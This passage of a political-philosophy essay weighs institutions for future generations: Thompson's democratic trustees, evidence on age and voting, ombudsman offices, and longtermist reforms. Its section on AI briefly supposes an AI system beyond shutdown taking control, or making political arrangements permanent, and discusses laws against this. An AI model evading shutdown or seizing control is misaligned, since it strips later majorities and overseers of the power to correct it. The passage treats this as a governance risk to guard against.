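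For many long-term problems, the power to propose bills is more useful than the power to delay them. If existing law neglects the future, delaying new laws does nothing to improve it, whereas a bill can force legislators to take a public position. Thompson's more demanding version of trusteeship, which requires citizens to improve the institutions they inherit, needs a power of this kind. His own list gives trustees some initiative, since they could seek legislation on political rights and recommend conventions.

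But a right to propose does not protect against a majority that is entrenching itself. Once the spending rule is in force, the office could introduce a bill to repeal it, and 11 members could defeat the bill. A suspension would take effect before the rule bound anyone. Thompson can also say that his trustees never have the last word, because a court does. But that court is usually unelected too, so this only partly answers Tremmel's worry about legitimacy. The Roman tribunes could both block and propose, and trustees with a narrow mandate could have both powers too.

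### Do younger voters look further ahead?

Shifting votes from the old to the young would reduce presentism only if young people were more willing to support long-term policies. The philosopher Tyler John reviews the evidence in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* and finds no systematic link between age and this willingness. Some studies of how steeply people discount delayed rewards find that discounting rises with age, about as many find that it falls, and others find no relationship. Many of these studies used delays of less than a year, so they are a poor test of whether having fewer years left to live affects discounting. However, the three studies with delays of at least ten years also have conflicting results.

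John also cites a survey by Alan Jacobs and J. Scott Matthews, who asked 1,213 Americans of voting age about a pension reform that would impose taxes and benefit cuts now to prevent much larger ones later. Age had no discernible effect on the answers. The main obstacles to support were doubts about whether the reform would work and whether later politicians would keep to it.

Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues studied 305 referendums in Switzerland and 82 internationally, and concluded that people vote for what benefits them at their stage of life. John replies that most of the questions, such as those on school spending and unemployment benefits, set living age groups against each other, so the votes are little evidence of anyone's time horizon. The same objection applies to a finding Tremmel cites, that the odds of supporting a large increase in child benefits fall by around 4 per cent with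 each year of age. Votes on the environment are a partial exception. In the Swiss votes, a 20-year-old was 10 per cent more likely than an 80-year-old to take the environmental side, but the international study found no clear effect of age on votes about environmental legislation.

This weakens Thompson's claim that older electorates make democracies more presentist, at least for distant generations. He concedes that age-based rights do not directly address those generations, and defends the rights partly as a signal that representatives should look ahead. But they are hard to reconcile with his case against reserved seats. He faults Dobson for giving some citizens two votes, and extra votes for parents would do the same. Defenders of age-weighted voting can say that the inequality evens out over a lifetime because everyone is young once, but this defence doesn't cover extra votes for parents,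 since not everyone becomes one.

### What has happened to existing offices

Israel created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2001, and Hungary created an ombudsman in 2008. Tremmel reports that the Israeli commissioner could take up any subject on parliament's agenda except defence and foreign affairs, while the Hungarian office dealt only with the environment. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) write that both had real power, including a suspensive veto. Both also faced political opposition from those who found them too intrusive. Critics in Israel also objected to the office's funding, and it closed after about five years (in 2006 according to Tremmel, 2005 according to Averchenkova and colleagues). Hungary ended its separate office in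 2011 and since 2012 has had a deputy commissioner for future generations inside its national human rights institution.

These cases complicate Thompson's view that weakness is the main danger, because each office was abolished or lost its independence after using powers much like the ones he proposes. His narrower mandate might have made them fewer enemies, since a trustee of the democratic process would have had no reason to interfere with most environmental or economic policy. But it would also have brought them into conflict with governments that were weakening the courts or rewriting the electoral rules, and such governments are the most likely to abolish a body that objects.

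Almost all the bodies that now represent future generations have only soft powers, such as consultation and recommendation, according to a 2024 review by Michael Rose that Averchenkova and colleagues cite. Many take part in setting the agenda or evaluating a policy afterwards, but few take part in drafting and adopting measures, which is when Thompson's trustees would need to act.

The Welsh Future Generations Commissioner, an office created in 2015, is the partial exception. The commissioner can review a public body's conduct and make recommendations, and the body must publish a response giving reasons for any it does not follow. Like Thompson's impact statement, this requirement makes officials justify themselves in public, although it concerns well-being in general. The best-known success came in 2019, when the Welsh government dropped a £1.4 billion motorway extension around Newport that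 the commissioner had opposed. The first minister said the law that created the office had been instrumental in the decision.

The office's influence depends on persuasion and has been uneven. BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that the Wales Audit Office found the law was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", and that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. The 2019 decision also did not settle the motorway question. In October 2026 the commissioner issued another public warning before an announcement about the M4, according to Future Generations Wales' *Don't take Wales backwards, warns Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*.

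Averchenkova and colleagues suggest a middle course: governments must consider such a body's advice at critical stages and explain publicly when they reject it. They also stress cross-party support and a clear basis in law. They cite a six-country survey that found more than 75 per cent support for institutions of this kind, so public hostility does not seem to be the main obstacle. But people can support an institution in a survey without having to accept any of its decisions.

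Attempts to create a guardian at the United Nations have made less progress. Caney (2022), in *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations*, traces the idea to Malta's 1992 proposal for a guardian entitled to argue for future generations before institutions whose decisions could affect them. Thompson noted in 2010 that member states had always blocked such proposals. In 2021 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a less ambitious special envoy. Member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, but only "took note" of the envoy. Their budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025 (Tilbury 2026, *Future Generations in Global Governance*). The UN's page tracking the proposal, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and continuing reforms.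 The General Assembly will review the declaration in 2028.

Thompson suggests that some of the disagreement over a UN guardian would ease if its task were to protect the democratic process. That seems doubtful, because many member states are not democracies, and their governments would probably accept a guardian of the climate more readily than a guardian of free elections.

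## Longtermist proposals for existential risk and AI

Longtermists have proposed several institutions that resemble Thompson's, but direct use of his work is hard to find. The clearest trace is in *Institutions for Future Generations*, a list of 33 proposals that Tyler John posted online in 2019. The entry on contingency trust funds repeats a sentence from Thompson almost word for word, except that at the end the government pays for damage to "future generations" instead of "the democratic process". Another entry covers institutions for protecting future democracy. The text of the post doesn't name Thompson, though John writes that very few of the ideas are his own and that some come from existing literature.

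The closest parallel to Thompson's list of powers is *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a 2021 chapter by John and the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the best-known advocates of longtermism. They propose posterity impact statements, as Thompson did in 2010, but cite a British bill as the precedent. The reference list of their open draft includes four other pieces from the 2016 book that contains Thompson's chapter, but nothing by Thompson. He is also absent from the bibliographies of John's later paper on rewarding politicians in retrospect and of Schmidt and Barrett's work. These writers may well have known his work, but the similarities are not evidence that he influenced them.

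### Four reforms and a wider mandate

John and MacAskill trace short-termism to what political actors know, what they want, and the institutions they work in. They want governments to introduce three fairly modest reforms now:

- **Research institutes** inside government would track long-term trends and forecast the effects of policies. One model is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, when Congress closed it.
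- **Futures assemblies** would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Each would have 50 to 250 citizens, drawn by lot, who would serve for about two years on a salary like a national legislator's.
- **Posterity impact statements** would accompany any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. The penalty for a harmful bill could be mere embarrassment, or its sponsors might have to pay a premium to insure against the expected damage.

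The fourth reform, a speculative one for the coming decades and centuries, is an upper house of the legislature that would work only for the well-being of future generations. No bill could become law without its consent. Its members would be citizens chosen by lot, some of them from among experts, and their sole constitutional task would be to set and pursue measurable long-term targets. John and MacAskill leave this reform for later because they think the Israeli and Hungarian offices show that bodies with decisive powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government.

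The upper house would have a wider mandate and more power than Thompson's trustees. Suppose the lower house votes to halve a carbon tax. Thompson's trustees would have no grounds to object unless the cut impaired later citizens' ability to decide things for themselves, but the upper house could reject it outright. Now suppose the lower house votes to postpone the next election by five years. The trustees could suspend the law and challenge it in court. The upper house could veto it, but if its targets covered only emissions, incomes and health, its mandate would give members no reason to. John and MacAskill also want a strong constitution that protects the basic rights of present and future people, so a court might still block the postponement. Their scheme would therefore rely on a separate safeguard to protect self-government, which is the whole purpose of Thompson's trustees.

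### Who would make them care?

The physicist Jess Riedel questioned these proposals using public choice theory, which studies how officials and interest groups pursue their own ends through politics. He asked what would stop interest groups with short-term aims from capturing the research institutes, and why members of a futures assembly would benefit future people just because they were told to, with no enforcement or feedback. He also suspected that people would use posterity impact statements to block projects for near-term reasons, as they already do with environmental impact statements. People can at least often check whether an environmental statement was right within a reasonable time.

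John replied that professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, which would make capture harder. He conceded that the assembly had no strong mechanism for making its members care more about the future. It was meant to stop elections, fundraising and party conflict from obstructing the concern people already have. He found the point about impact statements the hardest to answer, and suggested that an independent body might write them.

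Riedel's criticism also applies to Thompson, who relies on the trustees' role to keep them honest. Thompson's narrower mandate makes obstruction a little harder. An opponent of a new railway could easily find some long-term effect on welfare to complain about, but would struggle to show that the railway restricts later majorities.

In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John tries to supply the missing incentive with money. Members of a futures assembly would receive a pension bonus about thirty years later, and the assembly then in office would decide its size. The assembly of 2060 would judge the assembly of 2030, and the assembly of 2090 would judge the assembly of 2060, partly on whether it had judged the 2030 assembly properly. Members in 2030 would therefore have a reason to think about what people in 2090 and later generations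 will value.

If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, the scheme depends on confidence that its members will judge fairly without a bonus of their own. If nobody knows, each assembly can expect a successor. The economist Charlotte Siegmann proves in an appendix that the second arrangement can work when

$$\gamma < 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the personal benefit an auditor gets from awarding a predecessor one pound, and $\delta$ is the fraction of a pound's value that the auditor loses by waiting for their own bonus, because they might die first, the state might abolish the scheme, or they might prefer money now. If $\delta$ is 0.6, the benefit from awarding a pound must be worth less than 40 pence. If it were worth 50 pence, the bonus for honest auditing would have to grow by a quarter with each generation to stop auditors from rewarding everyone, and after ten generations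 it would be more than nine times as large.

Even when the condition holds, the proof shows only that long-term cooperation is possible. A line of assemblies could also settle into paying every predecessor regardless of merit. John expects the assembly's official purpose to discourage this and the public to abolish any assembly that did it. But relying on abolition makes living voters the final check, and the scheme was supposed to correct their short-termism. He also doubts that the incentive could extend much beyond a thousand years.

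John would give the assembly mainly advisory powers. In a footnote he suggests stronger options, including a power to delay harmful legislation, subject to review by the courts or a supermajority of legislators. That power is very close to Thompson's suspensive intervention, although John's assembly could use it in any area of policy. His bonuses would suit Thompson's trustees rather well, because an auditor in 2060 could tell more easily whether elections had stayed free than whether a policy had raised the welfare of people in 2200. They would also give trustees a financial reason to avoid angering a government that might abolish the scheme. John suggests that the state should guarantee an audit even if the scheme is abolished, but a government willing to dismantle elections might not honour the guarantee.

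### Does trusteeship cover extinction?

Schmidt and Barrett define institutional longtermism as the view that we should often give significant weight to the very long-term effects of institutions when we evaluate them. They think it may be easier to defend than longtermism about individual choices. A state can do far more than a donor, and its institutions can shape a society for centuries. A person who wants to favour their own children may also have less demanding moral duties than a legislature, which we already expect to be impartial.

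Some writers distinguish "medium" longtermism, which considers roughly the next few thousand years, from "full" longtermism, which considers millions or billions. Thompson's principle fits the medium kind fairly well, since it concerns the condition of the institutions that later people inherit. Full longtermism depends much more on preventing extinction, whereas Thompson's principle aims to leave later majorities enough control and so assumes that there will be future citizens with a democratic state.

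A duty to make sure that future citizens exist therefore needs another argument, and the strongest one appeals to the value of their lives. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that, if humanity stays on Earth, the expected number of future people is $10^{14}$, or about 10,000 for everyone alive today. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives in expectation. The argument doesn't require anyone to have been wronged, so it doesn't matter that people who never exist can't complain.

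The argument requires that adding happy lives makes the world better, which many philosophers deny. It also depends on humanity becoming much safer later. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10 per cent per century, surviving this century would gain us only about nine more on average, and the enormous number would shrink accordingly. Schmidt and Barrett note that full longtermists arguably have to believe that we live in a "time of perils" that will soon pass. The argument is also difficult for Thompson because he rejects maximising total welfare. He could reject the calculation and still accept that extinction would be terrible, but he would then be relying on a duty of beneficence that his principle doesn't contain.

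Thompson values the democratic process because it gives people a voice in the laws that bind them, and after extinction there would be nobody to bind. This makes it hard to argue on his terms that trustees should prevent extinction because it would end the democratic process they hold in trust. Schmidt and Barrett describe a similar problem for a general duty to promote justice, and a duty to promote democracy faces it too. If the duty is only to prevent injustice, extinction would fulfil it. If it is to bring about as much justice as possible, it seems to favour larger populations, although nobody thinks a country is more just because more people live in it.

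Thompson's trustees could still act on many existential risks (risks of extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss). A pathogen that could kill everyone could also kill a tenth of the population and leave the rest under emergency rule, and protecting later citizens from that falls within the trustees' mandate. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Schmidt and Barrett cite, give governments a second reason to act, arguing that most measures against extinction would pass rich countries' cost-benefit tests even if only living people counted. Neither reason supports the longtermist view that extinction may be much worse than a near-extinction from which humanity recovers.

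### AI and the power to change course

Trusteeship applies more directly to the danger that AI could make a political arrangement permanent. Schmidt and Barrett describe two ways this might happen. Bryan Caplan argues that AI-driven surveillance and life-extension technology might allow a dictator to hold power for a very long time. MacAskill considers an artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking) that becomes extremely powerful and keeps its original goals or values. Schmidt and Barrett take the risk of locking in mistaken values as a reason to prefer free societies, which are better at experimenting and less likely to commit permanently to something contested.

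Thompson's principle adds an objection that would hold even if the values were good. If a government in 2040 gave an AI system permanent control of taxation, elections would continue, but no later parliament could change the tax rates. Even if the system ran taxation well, citizens would have lost competent control over one of their main collective decisions. A trustee could say so without knowing what rates they would have chosen.

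Such a system would also weaken Beckman's argument that the present can't rule the future. Gosseries pointed out that today's officials can't travel forward in time to enforce a law, but an AI system that kept obeying today's legislators could enforce it for them. Later people would then not be free to change our laws, and some of them would be ruled by people who had died.

The implications of trusteeship are less clear for laws meant to prevent this. Gregory and Maheshwari, two critics of institutional longtermism, give the example of a constitutional amendment that would require 90 per cent approval to alter AI safety protocols. Suppose the protocols forbid anyone to run a powerful AI system that public authorities cannot shut down. If a careless majority repealed them and such a system took control, every later majority would lose its power to decide. The amendment might pass Thompson's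 competence test, because it could protect self-government from an irreversible mistake.

But 11 members of a 100-seat legislature could then block any change, including one that would make the protocols stricter, as they could with the spending cap. Suppose engineers discover in 2045 that the approved shutdown method doesn't work on new systems, and 85 members vote to replace it. The vote would fail, and the ineffective method would remain the approved one. Technical standards go out of date too quickly for a threshold this high.

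A less restrictive law could provide most of the same protection. The constitution might require that no AI system be beyond the control of later legislatures, and protect that rule as firmly as it protects regular elections. Ordinary legislation would set the technical protocols. A simple majority could tighten them at once, but loosening them would take two votes with an election in between. A defender of the 90 per cent rule could reply that two successive majorities might both be wrong, and that a single mistake could be disastrous. That might justify a higher threshold for a few prohibitions whose removal could be catastrophic. It doesn't justify making every protocol almost impossible to change, because keeping an outdated one could also be disastrous.

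AI companies can also create their own trustees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles the trustees Thompson proposes in some ways, though nothing suggests that he inspired it. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust's purpose was the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, a much broader mandate than protecting democratic capacities. Its five trustees had no financial stake in the company and would choose their own successors, whereas Thompson prefers a public commission or a citizens' assembly. Anthropic's trustees could not suspend a decision, but they could elect and remove a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, while Thompson would have an independent court check his trustees.

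### Would such institutions displace democracy?

Gregory and Maheshwari argue that the 90 per cent rule is typical of what longtermism needs. In an essay aimed at Schmidt and Barrett, they claim that institutions able to protect the far future must have five features:

- permanence, through constitutional protection from abolition and guaranteed funding
- irreversibility, so that later majorities can hardly ever overturn their decisions
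- expert authority, with specialists making binding decisions
- insulation from voters, for instance through terms of twenty years
- priority for future people, whose numbers mean that their interests outweigh those of the living whenever the two conflict

Gregory and Maheshwari think democracy depends on the opposite arrangements, in which officials must regularly have their authority renewed and answer to people who live alongside them, later majorities can reverse earlier decisions, and the future stays open to dispute. They admit that democracies already have some long-lasting, insulated bodies, such as the US Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve. But they worry that a state that adopted all five features across many areas of policy might still hold elections while leaving voters with little control. They allow that this loss of control may be justified to secure humanity's survival,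 provided longtermists stop calling the result democratic.

A reader commented on the essay that a pure longtermist might like these features but doesn't need them. A policy that a simple majority can repeal may still do a lot of good for the future. Someone who cared only about animals might likewise want animal welfare laws that 90 per cent of voters could not repeal, but that doesn't make animal welfare incompatible with democracy. A state could spend, say, a tenth of its resources on the long term and decide how to use the rest in the usual way. The reader added that longtermists have their own reason to leave important decisions to later people, who will probably know more.

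The reply refutes the claim that longtermism *requires* all five features. John and MacAskill's futures assembly is a counterexample, since ordinary citizens would serve for two years and give advice that a government could ignore. Gregory and Maheshwari also treat locking in the values of a powerful AI as a typical longtermist measure, although Schmidt and Barrett regard it as a danger to avoid. Gregory and Maheshwari's better point is that a government can underfund or ignore a weak institution, and the uneven record of advisory bodies partly supports this. Longtermists who respond by asking for stronger powers move closer to the institutions that Gregory and Maheshwari describe. John and MacAskill's upper house would be insulated from voters and could block any law, but it could not impose its own, so the interests of future people would not automatically prevail.

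Thompson's trustees fit the description only in part. They don't give future people priority, because present citizens may restrict later ones if they can justify it, and even the more demanding version of trusteeship doesn't ask present citizens to give up their own control. The trustees need not be experts, since ordinary citizens could fill the office. Thompson also wants nearly the opposite of irreversibility. His trustees' suspensions are temporary, and they would spend much of their time challenging other people's attempts at entrenchment.

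Permanence is harder to rule out. Thompson doesn't say how difficult it should be to abolish the trustees, but if a bare majority could do it quickly, a government planning to rig the electoral rules would abolish them first. The office therefore needs some entrenchment, though by Thompson's own test it should have no more than it needs to do its job. Requiring two votes with an election in between would again be reasonable, since it would let a settled majority get rid of trustees who had abused their position.

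The concern about insulation from voters plainly applies to Thompson's trustees, who would answer to no electorate. Many democracies insulate judges and electoral officials for similar reasons, but Gregory and Maheshwari are right that this has a drawback. The drawback is smaller when the trustees can only delay a measure, must persuade a court, and cannot act on energy, taxes or pensions. It would grow quickly if they took on the wider mandate that most longtermists want.
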